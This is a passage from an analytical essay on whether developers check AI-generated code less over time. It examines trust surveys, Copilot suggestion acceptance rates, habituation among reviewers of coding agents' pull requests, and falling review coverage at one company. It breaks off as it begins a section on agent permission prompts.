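| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the four answers that include any trust. A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could easily have chosen the first answer in 2026 without changing her mind. So the jump from 31% to 87% isn't a usable trend or evidence that caution collapsed. Trust may well have risen in 2026, given how much the tools have improved, but we can't measure the increase from these two questions.

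The most popular answer, trusting AI when its output is easy to verify, is also the most relevant to checking, but it is ambiguous. It could mean that respondents verify the output each time, or that they feel safe because they could verify it if necessary.

In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily AI users view AI at least somewhat positively, compared with 62% of all respondents. The survey compares people at one point in time, so the difference may only mean that people who like AI use it more often. The question also measures a general attitude toward AI. Such attitudes had no significant relationship with reported critical thinking in the survey by Lee and colleagues, but they did predict how many errors people accepted in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

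Repeated surveys outside software provide even less direct evidence about checking. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, reports on the third annual survey by WalkMe, a company that sells AI software to businesses. Of 2,037 working adults in the United States, 90% felt confident using AI, while 24.6% said it works on the first try. WalkMe's chief executive sees overconfidence in this, but workers who expect to need several attempts can still be confident of getting a usable result, and they have to inspect the first attempt at least briefly to know that it failed. Confidence in using AI is also different from confidence in the AI, and the article reports no question about checking.

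### How often developers say they check

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) comes closer to addressing verification. In October 2025, the company surveyed 1,149 developers and other technology workers worldwide who had used AI at work in the previous year. Only 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it (recording the change in the project's history).

Sonar asked developers how far they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", not how often they check. Of those surveyed, 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% were neutral and 14% disagreed. Developers who somewhat agree that they "always" check presumably check most of the time. Yet ITPro reported that "fewer than half say they review it before committing", which counts developers who sometimes skip a check as not checking. In the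 same survey, 95% of developers reported spending at least some effort on reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% called that effort moderate or substantial.

The headline that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code to be functionally correct likewise counts everyone except the 4% who completely agreed that they trust it. Some developers surely distrust AI code and commit it unchecked anyway, as the two headlines together suggest, but the figures don't show how many. The 96% includes people with only mild doubts, and anyone who occasionally skips a check is left out of the 48% who always check.

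Sonar has a commercial interest in these results because it sells SonarQube, a code-checking tool that it calls "the essential verification layer for AI code" in the report. It also advertises that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to experience outages caused by AI-generated code. This is a reason to prefer the full distribution of answers to the headlines, though it doesn't make the survey's numbers wrong.

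One question in the survey asked whether the growing use of AI had changed respondents' approach to code quality. 36% said they had become more rigorous in their reviews, and 12% said less rigorous. Most of the others saw no significant change or were still working out what to do. For code security, 37% said they had become more rigorous and 7% less. If these answers are accurate, AI has led more teams to tighten their checks than to relax them.

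There are reasons to doubt respondents who say their teams have become more rigorous. Few people like to admit to an employer, a surveyor or themselves that they have become sloppy, and respondents were describing their team's practice from memory. The question also doesn't specify a starting point for the comparison. A team that tightened its reviews when it first adopted AI and has relaxed them since could still truthfully report being more rigorous than before AI arrived. So the answers are evidence against the idea that AI makes everybody careless, but they don't rule out that checking declines with longer use.

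Sonar also compared developers by how often they use AI. Correcting or rewriting AI-generated code was named as a major source of tedious work by 25% of those who use AI several times a day and 15% of those who use it weekly or occasionally. Heavy users therefore still correct AI code, but because they also generate more of it, they could spend more time on corrections while checking a smaller share of what they commit. The survey doesn't separate people by how many months or years they have used AI.

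DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, uses better wording in its *Survey Questions*. It asks how much effort people put into "critically evaluating an AI's response for accuracy". It also asks how much they trusted the quality of AI-generated code over the last three months, and specifying a period avoids the problem with "ever". Researchers could put both questions to the same developers every few months, and record when each started using AI, to see whether reported effort falls as trust rises. They would still need to compare the answers with behaviour, because what reviewers say about their checking can differ from where they look.

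## Acceptance of code completions over months of use

Coding tools log some of what developers do, rather than what they say in surveys about their checking. Much of this data concerns code completions, the suggestions that tools such as GitHub Copilot show in grey text when a programmer pauses while typing. During Copilot's first year on general release, users accepted a growing share of these suggestions. They may have been checking less, but the acceptance rate can rise for several other reasons, and it doesn't measure any checking they did after accepting a suggestion.

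### From grey text to kept code

A programmer can press Tab to accept a suggestion, press Escape to dismiss it, or keep typing. The acceptance rate is the share of all suggestions shown that are accepted, so a suggestion the programmer never noticed lowers it as much as one she read and found wrong. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that JetBrains, which makes code editors, also tracks how often users actively dismiss a suggestion with the Escape key, a mouse click or a cursor movement.

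An accepted suggestion may not stay in the code for long. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, counted what happened to suggestions at each stage for 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks in early 2022.

| Stage | Average per user | Share of suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Moments when a suggestion might have been appropriate | 13,085 | |
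| Suggestions shown | 1,872 | 100% |
| Accepted | 504 | 27% |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 | 20% |
| Accepted and completely unchanged after ten minutes | 241 | 13% |

The same behaviour therefore gives a rate of 27%, 20% or 13%, depending on what counts as acceptance. The definition also made a large difference for Ansible Lightspeed, a tool that writes code for automating IT systems. Its returning users accepted 65.9% of suggestions, but Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, found that users later deleted 18% of the accepted suggestions and rewrote at least half of the code in each of another 7%. Excluding these, and a few in which users replaced a critical part, reduces the rate to 49.1%.

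Acceptance also varies with the size of a suggestion. Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* that developers at ZoomInfo, a business-data company, accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines. Accepting part of a suggestion counted as accepting all of it.

Ziegler and colleagues warn that a tool maker could raise the acceptance rate by cutting suggestions in half. Suppose a developer accepts 30 suggestions out of 100. If the tool splits each one in two, she accepts both halves of the 30 she wants, but sees only the first half of each of the 70 she rejects. Her acceptance rate rises to 60 out of 130, or 46%, though she accepts the same code.

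### GitHub's first-year figures

The main evidence that acceptance rises with use is *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023), an analysis of data from 934,533 Copilot users. According to *GitHub*, ITPro's news report on the paper, users accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months and 32.1% in the next three, with the rate approaching 34% in the sixth month.

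Dohmke and colleagues attribute the rise to developers learning to use Copilot, becoming more comfortable with it, and trusting it more as they saw how its code turned out. They also credit improvements to the product. If trust did grow, developers may well have checked less, as the economising account predicts, but Dohmke and colleagues measured neither trust nor checking.

It presents the rise as a gain in productivity, partly because Ziegler and colleagues had found that people with higher acceptance rates felt more productive. That correlation was weak (0.24), and feeling productive did not correlate with the share of accepted suggestions that were unchanged after ten minutes. So the acceptance rate partly reflects how useful people find the tool, which is different from whether they accepted the right code.

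The rise is about five more suggestions accepted per hundred, which is small compared with the differences between people. Dohmke and colleagues divided developers into fifths by their GitHub activity before they used Copilot. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most active 26.2%. If GitHub activity is a fair proxy for programming experience, more experienced programmers accept a smaller share of suggestions, even though people accept more as they gain experience with the tool.

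Because of such differences, the average acceptance rate can change when the mix of users changes. Ziegler and colleagues found that users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The day itself had little effect. People who did more of their coding at weekends accepted more in general, and everyone accepted more on the days they usually worked.

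ZoomInfo's 33% acceptance rate covers 26 days in late 2024, more than a year after the company began giving its developers Copilot. GitHub's users had about the same rate after six months, so this isn't evidence that acceptance keeps rising. Bakal and colleagues did see a slight upward trend within the 26 days, but they didn't group developers by how long each had used the tool.

### Other reasons for acceptance to rise

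Users may accept more suggestions over time because they learn to phrase their requests better. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, observed 21 programmers using Copilot. One of them wrote a comment asking for the position of the largest value in a table of correlations, and Copilot suggested code that returned the value itself. The programmer reworded the comment to ask for the two most correlated features, and accepted the next suggestion. Someone who had learnt to phrase the request that way from the start would have accepted one suggestion out of one instead of one out of two, without checking any less.

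Acceptance may also rise because the model improves. Ziegler and colleagues report that Copilot ran on OpenAI's Codex model in early 2022, and Dohmke and colleagues report that it ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo a year later. If suggestions got better in between, developers would have accepted more of them even if they checked just as carefully.

A tool can also raise acceptance by showing fewer poor suggestions. JetBrains ran A/B tests of a filter that hides suggestions the user is unlikely to accept, giving it to some users but not others over the same period. De Moor and colleagues report that the filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. With that increase, a starting rate of 30% would rise to between 40% and 44%, two or three times the rise in GitHub's data. The users with the filter had no obvious reason to be less careful than those without it.

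In another test of filtering, *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) reports that the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. The number of accepted suggestions rose only slightly, from 427 to 486, while the number shown fell from 2,319 to 1,422. De Moor and colleagues report that Copilot has also used a model to decide when to request a suggestion. Changes to that model could therefore have affected GitHub's figures.

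Finally, dissatisfied users may leave. Suppose 100 developers start using a tool. Fifty of them accept 24% of its suggestions and the other fifty accept 34%, so the mean is 29%. If 40 of the developers in the first group quit, the mean for the remaining 60 is

(10 × 24% + 50 × 34%) / 60 = 32.3%

Acceptance has risen by more than three points although nobody has changed how they judge a suggestion.

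Many people stop using these tools. Of those who tried Ansible Lightspeed, 45% used it the next day and only 14% on the thirtieth day. It was a free preview, and many people may just have been trying it out, so developers whose employers bought them a licence would probably keep using it longer.

However, drop-out is unlikely to explain all of GitHub's rise. In an appendix, Dohmke and colleagues estimate that, for a given number of suggestions shown, people accept more of them the longer ago they started. They say this still holds with individual fixed effects, though they don't print those estimates. This method compares each user only with themselves, so it would find no rise in the example of the 100 developers.

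But fixed effects can't separate growing familiarity from improvements to Copilot over the same months. People whose acceptance was already rising may also be more likely to stay.

### Rejecting without reading

Acceptance can even rise because people inspect more suggestions. In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers accepted about 80% of the suggestions they were verifying while these were on screen, but only 7% of those that appeared while they were writing new functionality, when they mostly kept typing.

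Suppose a developer accepts 80% of the suggestions she stops to verify and 7% of the rest. If she verifies 30 suggestions out of 100, her acceptance rate is 28.9%. If she verifies 37, it is 34%. She could reproduce GitHub's entire rise by verifying more suggestions and judging them just as strictly. There is no evidence that this happened, but the example shows that the acceptance rate is a poor measure of checking.

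A high rejection rate isn't evidence of careful checking, since a developer who rejects two-thirds of the suggestions she sees may have read very little of them. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal, because pilot studies showed that people who rejected a suggestion that quickly hadn't considered it.

### Checking after acceptance

Programmers can also check a completion after accepting it. Mozannar and colleagues gave participants programming tasks of up to 20 minutes and recorded their screens. Immediately afterwards, participants watched the recording and labelled each short segment with one of 12 activities. Verifying suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took up 14%.

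Programmers did some of this verification after pressing Tab. Participants labelled 61 segments as "deferring thought", meaning they accepted a suggestion without fully verifying it but planned to do so later. Some wanted to see the code in the editor's usual colours, which are easier to read than the grey text of a suggestion. Others were waiting for the rest of the code. For example, when Copilot writes a program line by line, one line may call a function that it hasn't suggested yet, so there is little point in judging that line alone.

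Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion and defer checking it, so the time from display to acceptance is a poor measure of verification effort. Mozannar and colleagues found that this time averaged 3.25 seconds for deferred suggestions, but 15.21 seconds once they included the time participants spent verifying after acceptance. Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had deferred, compared with 18% of those they had verified before accepting. However, they verified only about half of the deferred suggestions immediately after accepting them, and it isn't clear how many of the others they ever checked.

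Suppose the developer of the billing software gets used to her assistant and begins to accept suggestions first and read them afterwards. Her time to accept falls, and her acceptance rate rises because she now accepts some suggestions that she will delete a minute later. If she stopped reading altogether, the log would look the same up to the moment she pressed Tab, so only what she does after that can distinguish the two cases.

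For this reason, Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring the share of accepted suggestions that remain in the code after some period, such as ten minutes. If acceptance rises while that share falls, people are probably leaving more of their checking until after they accept. If both rise, the suggestions may have improved, or people may have stopped looking for errors, since unnoticed errors also remain in the code.

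In an experiment reported in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students on an introductory programming course a completion tool that occasionally suggested a deliberately misleading line, such as one that decreased a counter the student needed to increase. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key were much more likely to accept the misleading ones (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This correlation is partly built into the measure, because anyone who accepts every suggestion also accepts every misleading one.

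Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to accept fewer misleading lines, but the association was weak (−0.26). Those who looked for less time also ran their code more often, so some may have been testing the code instead of reading it. Time on screen did not reliably indicate attention even under controlled conditions, though the study covered only students in a single session, and professionals may behave differently.

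### Following the same developers

A better study would follow the same developers from their first month with a tool to their sixth, and record how long they take to accept suggestions and what they later edit or delete. No such data seems to be public. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It analyzes two years of JetBrains logs from 800 developers, starting in October 2022. Half of them used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and the other half never used it.

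| Average change per month | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions, including undos | +102 | +7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | No significant trend | −0.46 |
| Switches back to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

AI users' deletions grew much faster than those of non-users, which suggests that AI users weren't passively accepting whatever the assistant wrote. They also typed more, and people who type more make more typing mistakes to correct. But this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because deletions grew by about 17 for every additional 100 characters typed among AI users, compared with about 10 among non-users.

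The logs don't record which deletions removed AI-written code. A developer could delete more because she checks closely, because the assistant produces more bad code, or because she tries more ideas and discards them. The trend runs over calendar months rather than months of AI use, and it begins before ChatGPT was released. The study included only developers who kept using the assistant until October 2024. Drop-out therefore can't have moved the average over time, but the results don't apply to people who gave up on the assistant.

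Sergeyuk and colleagues separately surveyed 62 developers who had used AI for coding. Since first adopting it, 61% had come to rely on it more and 15% less. But developers can rely on a tool more without checking it less. One regular user reported triple-checking AI-written code and still feeling uneasy about it.

### From completions to agents

Completions are also becoming a smaller part of how developers use AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that in March 2025, Cursor, an AI code editor, had 2.5 times as many users of tab completion as users of agents, which carry out whole tasks. Usage has since shifted towards agents, and in spring 2026 the company released a new interface for managing several of them at once. The shift is probably uneven, since Cursor reports that the most engaged 10% of its users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens (the units of text that models process) over a four-week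 period. The total volume of agent work is therefore a poor guide to how a typical user works.

This makes it harder to extend GitHub's trend to the present. If developers now give larger tasks to agents and keep completions for small edits, the remaining suggestions may be easier to judge at a glance, and acceptance could rise for that reason alone. Much of the important checking now happens when developers decide whether to approve a whole change or let an agent act without asking.

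## Reviewing pull requests written by coding agents

A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a code base that someone reviews before merging it. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, keeps reviewers' decisions and comments on public projects, so researchers can follow the same person's reviews over months. In the best-known study to do this, people approved agents' work more often and commented on it less as they gained experience with it. They may have been reading less carefully, but better code or fewer rounds of revision would produce much the same pattern.

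### The same reviewers, early and late

The records come from AIDev, a public dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan describe in *AIDev* (2026). According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), it contains 932,791 pull requests by coding agents, which the dataset's compilers identified from account names, labels and other traces the agents leave. Most studies use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. It covers five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot agent (a different product from Copilot's completions).

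Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied the 400 people in AIDev who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. They wrote 11,429 reviews within 207 days, mostly in the first seven months of 2025, with a median of 17 each. The researchers compared the early half of each person's reviews with the late half. They also divided the reviews into deciles of experience and pooled them across reviewers.

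| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, by half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approval rate, first and last decile | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes, first and last decile | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review, first and last decile | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from opening to review, by half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The two rows on approval describe the same trend. The gap between halves is smaller because each half averages over five deciles.

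In the second half of their reviews, 52% of reviewers approved more often than in the first, 28% approved less often and 20% didn't change. The average rise is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.000001), but the individual changes are mostly noise. If someone writes 17 reviews and approves a third of the time, the difference between their halves will vary by about 23 percentage points from luck alone, and the actual spread was 25 points. The data therefore show a modest average rise but not which reviewers changed, and some of those who approved less often may have become more lenient too.

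### What the approval rate counts

The approval rate is a share of reviews, not of pull requests. A reviewer on GitHub can approve, request changes or only comment, and may review the same pull request several times. Comment-only reviews fell from about 61% of reviews in the first decile to 52% in the last. This 8.9-point fall accounts for most of the 14.5-point rise in approvals, and a 5.6-point fall in requests for changes accounts for the rest.

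A reviewer's approval rate can rise without her becoming less strict if the agent's changes need fewer rounds of comments. Suppose the developer of the billing software comments on two versions of an agent's change to the refund logic and approves the third, so one of her three reviews is an approval. If the agent's next change needs only one round of comments, her rate rises to one in two, though she may have been equally strict both times. In the study, reviewers went from one approval in every 3.6 reviews to one in every 2.4. An average of 1.2 fewer rounds of comments per approved change would account for the entire rise.

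Fewer rounds could mean that the agent's first attempts were better, that people had learnt to give it clearer instructions, or that reviewers had stopped asking for improvements. The approval rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Leniency, size, experience and the choice of agent

Yu and colleagues checked whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone by collecting 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. General leniency would have raised approval rates for both human and agent work. Instead, the rate for human work fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' work rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July.

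This comparison is weaker than it looks. The July figure for human work, 22.2%, is based on only 207 reviews. Although 728 people had reviewed both kinds of work, only 26 had enough agent reviews in both periods to compare individuals, so the comparison is between groups whose members changed. A follow-up by some of the same researchers describes the human trend more cautiously, as having no clear direction.

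Even a perfect comparison with human work would show only that the change in approval rates was specific to agents, not why it happened. Approval could rise because agents write better code or because reviewers check it less closely. It could also rise because teams give agents more of the easy tasks and keep the hard ones, which would raise approval for agents and lower it for people even if reviewers were just as strict. In an account of ten months with the Copilot agent on dotnet/runtime, the core of its .NET software platform, Microsoft says that people kept the complex, judgement-heavy work and gave the agent more bounded tasks.

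The size of agents' changes stayed flat over the period, so reviewers were probably not approving more because there was less to read. But tasks can become easier without the changes getting shorter. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 82.1% of agents' documentation changes and 66.1% of their new features. It also found that new features' share of the work rose by 9.8 percentage points for Devin and 8.1 for Copilot. That should have made approval harder to get, so easier tasks are a poor explanation for the increase in approvals for these two agents, at least judging by broad task types.

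Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, because the agents improved during 2025. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. Experience had a positive coefficient for 65% of reviewers, while the date had one for only 46%. They conclude that experience drives the trend.

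A person's experience and the date always increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate. For someone who reviews two pull requests every week, they are perfectly correlated, and no regression can separate their effects. This is only possible when the pace of reviewing is irregular, such as during a busy fortnight or a holiday. If the correlation is 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is about 3.2 times as large as it would be with no correlation, and many of these regressions had fewer than 20 reviews. The 65% is some evidence for an effect of experience, but I would not claim more than that.

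 A more telling test would compare newcomers and veterans who review the same agent's work in the same month.

Finally, Yu and colleagues compared agents among reviewers with at least five reviews of a given agent. Approval of Copilot's work rose by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). Approval rose by 3.8 points for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and fell by 1.4 for Cursor, but the intervals for these three all include zero. In the smaller group who had reviewed several agents, approval of Copilot, Devin and Codex each rose by about 9 points. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers changed, since an improvement in one agent would not raise approval of the others. But all the agents received updates that year, and almost no reviewer had enough reviews of two agents for a direct comparison.

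The Copilot result also covers a period shorter than 207 days. Copilot's agent launched on 19 May 2025 and the data end in late July, so its reviewers had at most about ten weeks to change. They make up 241 of the 400 people in the study.

### Fewer comments, but not thinner ones

If reviewers were losing interest, their comments might also become shorter and vaguer. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested this in September 2026 on 10,104 inline comments from the same 400 reviewers.

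| Property of the comments | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| Lexical diversity (how little the vocabulary repeats) | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| Entropy (how varied the words are, in bits per word) | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| Technical specificity (code names, file paths and line references, relative to length) | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| Share with a suggested action, a question or code | 73.3% | 70.7% |

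None of these shows a significant trend. A correlation across only ten deciles can easily miss a real trend, but the differences are small, and the result was the same when the researchers looked only at longer comments.

The two papers are consistent. Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but their comments were about as long and as specific as before. In the June study, inline comments fell from 18.6 to 13.5 words per review, but dividing by the number of comments gives about 18 words per comment at the start and 17 at the end.

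The follow-up also examined whether approval or the technical specificity of comments changed first. Changes in approval predicted later changes in specificity, while the reverse held at only one of the four time lags tested. This counts against the idea that vaguer comments are an early sign of rising approval. It is less informative about scrutiny, because technical specificity showed no overall trend.

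The researchers found that reviewers' later comments differed in content from their earlier ones. They used a language model to represent each comment as a point in space. The average distance between a reviewer's earlier and later halves was 0.444, against 0.330 when the reviewer's comments were shuffled. But reviewers also move on to different features and projects, which would also change their comments.

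### Earned trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for the June results. Reviewers may have learnt that agents deserve more trust, felt pressure from a growing backlog to approve, or become habituated and approved by reflex. The researchers favour habituation combined with workload, mainly because comments fell as approval rose. They argue that earned trust alone would lead reviewers to approve more but inspect just as closely.

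Comments don't measure inspection, however. Roughly speaking,

comments per review = faults per change × share of faults the reviewer notices and writes up

Suppose early changes average 1.35 faults each and the reviewer comments on 75% of them, or 1.01 comments per change. That would fall to 0.79 if the agent improved to 1.05 faults per change and she stayed as careful as before, or if the agent stayed the same and she commented on only 58.5% of the faults. The observed fall in comments fits both explanations equally well.

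Yu and colleagues also report that reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to show larger drops in comments (a rank correlation of −0.56). Part of this pattern is expected, because an approval usually needs less explanation than a request for changes. If approvals had no inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.40, the shift in verdicts between the first and last decile would by itself lower the average from 1.01 to 0.81. With 0.3 comments per approval, the shift would still produce about two-thirds of the fall.

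Comments on agents' pull requests can also be instructions. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers of these pull requests in the AIDev dataset were often steering the agent rather than evaluating the code separately. Someone who learns to describe the task better at the start has less steering to do, so they may comment less without checking less. Comments also don't capture all scrutiny. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Hindi and colleagues in which most rejected agent pull requests had no inline comments.

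Even if reviewers did inspect less, they might have been choosing to save effort rather than becoming habituated. To support habituation, researchers would have to show that reviewers responded less to the same faults for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about the agent, as the experiments with changing security warnings did.

The longer delay before reviews is the main evidence for workload. The delay runs from the opening of the pull request to the review, so it includes the time the request spent waiting and, for a second review, the time the agent took to revise its work. It doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading, which would take something like eye tracking. In Microsoft's account, for example, an engineer on a flight used a phone to set the Copilot agent to work on nine changes, and estimated that each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review. A week later, three were still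 open, partly because reviewers hadn't got to them.

So the fall in comments is only weak evidence that reviewers became habituated rather than that agents earned their trust. The June study does show that experienced reviewers came to treat agents' work differently. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, but how much this would help depends on whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

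### Whether the agents' code got better

Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. Other studies from the same period give some indication of whether they had.

Pinna and colleagues tracked the share of reviewed pull requests that projects merged. Devin's share rose by 0.77 points a week over 32 weeks, from about 60% to 80%, even though it was taking on more features. The shares for Copilot and Codex were roughly flat from their first weeks. This is almost the reverse of the June study, in which individual reviewers' behaviour changed most towards Copilot and much less towards Devin.

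For Devin, the pattern looks more like the agent improving, or its users learning to use it, than like individual reviewers becoming careless. Copilot's pattern is harder to explain, because projects should have merged more of its code if that code had improved greatly or if reviewers had started approving it with little checking. Perhaps reviewers needed fewer rounds to reach the same decisions, or new, stricter reviewers kept arriving and offset the leniency of the experienced ones.

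In at least one project, Copilot's work did improve sharply in those weeks. When Microsoft's engineers first used the agent on dotnet/runtime in May 2025, a firewall stopped it from downloading the packages it needed, so it couldn't compile or test its own code. The team merged rather than closed 38.1% of the pull requests from before it began fixing the setup, and 69% of those from afterwards. There were only 24 pull requests in May and 13 in June, but the example shows that approval can rise within weeks for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's attention or even to a better model.

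*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated code checker on 1,210 bug fixes by agents that projects in AIDev had merged, and found that whether a fix was merged did not reliably reflect the quality of its code. A better sign of missed errors is how often developers later undo a change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for such reverts within 90 days of merging.

| Author of the merged change | Reverted within 90 days |
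|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Codex did much better than people and Devin somewhat worse, while the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from people. Reviewers were evidently not approving a lot of very bad code. But these results are averages for the whole period. To find out whether the additional approvals were justified, someone would have to compare reverts of changes that reviewers approved early and late in their experience with agents, and no such comparison seems to exist.

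The rates also depend heavily on the method. Kraishan searched for commits that looked like reverts and touched the file the pull request had changed most, so the results may include reverts of other changes to that file. Microsoft searched for pull requests with "revert" in the title and found that its team had reverted only 0.6% of Copilot's merged changes and 0.8% of all others. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that such choices, including how long to follow the code, can determine a study's conclusion.

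Counting reverts also misses faults that developers fix without undoing the whole change. Xia and Miller (2026) tracked code in 182 projects in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* and found that agents' contributions needed significantly more corrective maintenance than people's. For every 10-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review, the maintenance burden of its agent code was about 6% higher. This suggests that review catches some faults, although projects that skip reviews may also be less careful in other ways.

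### More agent changes get a review at all

The June study only includes changes that somebody reviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers changes merged without review, using the full history of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for pull requests written by humans.

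Both trends can be true, although Agarwal and colleagues present theirs as the opposite of the one Yu and colleagues found. A project might start reviewing every agent change while its experienced reviewers become quicker to approve. The two studies also use data from mostly different months, and much of the increase in review coverage came after the June study's data end.

People may have skipped some reviews deliberately, to save their attention for riskier work. Projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes.

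Whether independent review has become more or less common also depends on who counts as a reviewer. On average, the person who set the agent to work was the only human involved in 40.1% of a project's agent pull requests, whereas the author was the only human in the discussion for 21.5% of human-written ones. If the agent is treated as the author, the person who set it to work counts as an independent reviewer and independent review has become more common, but it has become much rarer if the agent is treated as a tool and that person is checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that their conclusions could reverse depending on such choices.

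A few heavy users can also change the average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source projects for AI research, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those with them. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. But the review rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", the contributors who automated most heavily.

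### Review inside companies

Reviewers on public projects, which depend partly on volunteers, can ignore a pull request, but company employees usually have less choice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

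The company reached its target after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
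| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

This is the clearest evidence that human review became less thorough, and it suggests that workload was the reason. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Habituation could have contributed, but if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for reviewing, the same pattern would appear without it.

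Reviewers don't seem to give AI-written code less attention than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those that the company had labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments. At dotnet/runtime, merged changes by Copilot had a median of 10 comments, compared with 7 for human work. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, report that AI-generated code at Google required more review effort. These comparisons show that AI code can get more attention than other code, but they don't show whether each reviewer's attention declines with experience.

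The thinner reviews did not lead to a visible increase in failures. Reverts as a share of all pull requests fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, and that some damage, such as code that nobody understands, would take longer to appear. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through after an AI review, without a person's approval.

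## Letting coding agents act without asking

Users review a pull request after the agent has finished, but while it works they also have to decide what it may do on their computers without asking. According to figures published by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, experienced users let the agent act without asking about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more. They may be checking less, or checking in a different way.

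### What the prompt asks and what each answer does

Suppose the developer of the billing software asks an agent to fix the refund logic. The agent reads files, edits them and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code by default asked for approval of every file change and shell command, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. Other agents ask less. When Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex edited files inside the project without asking.

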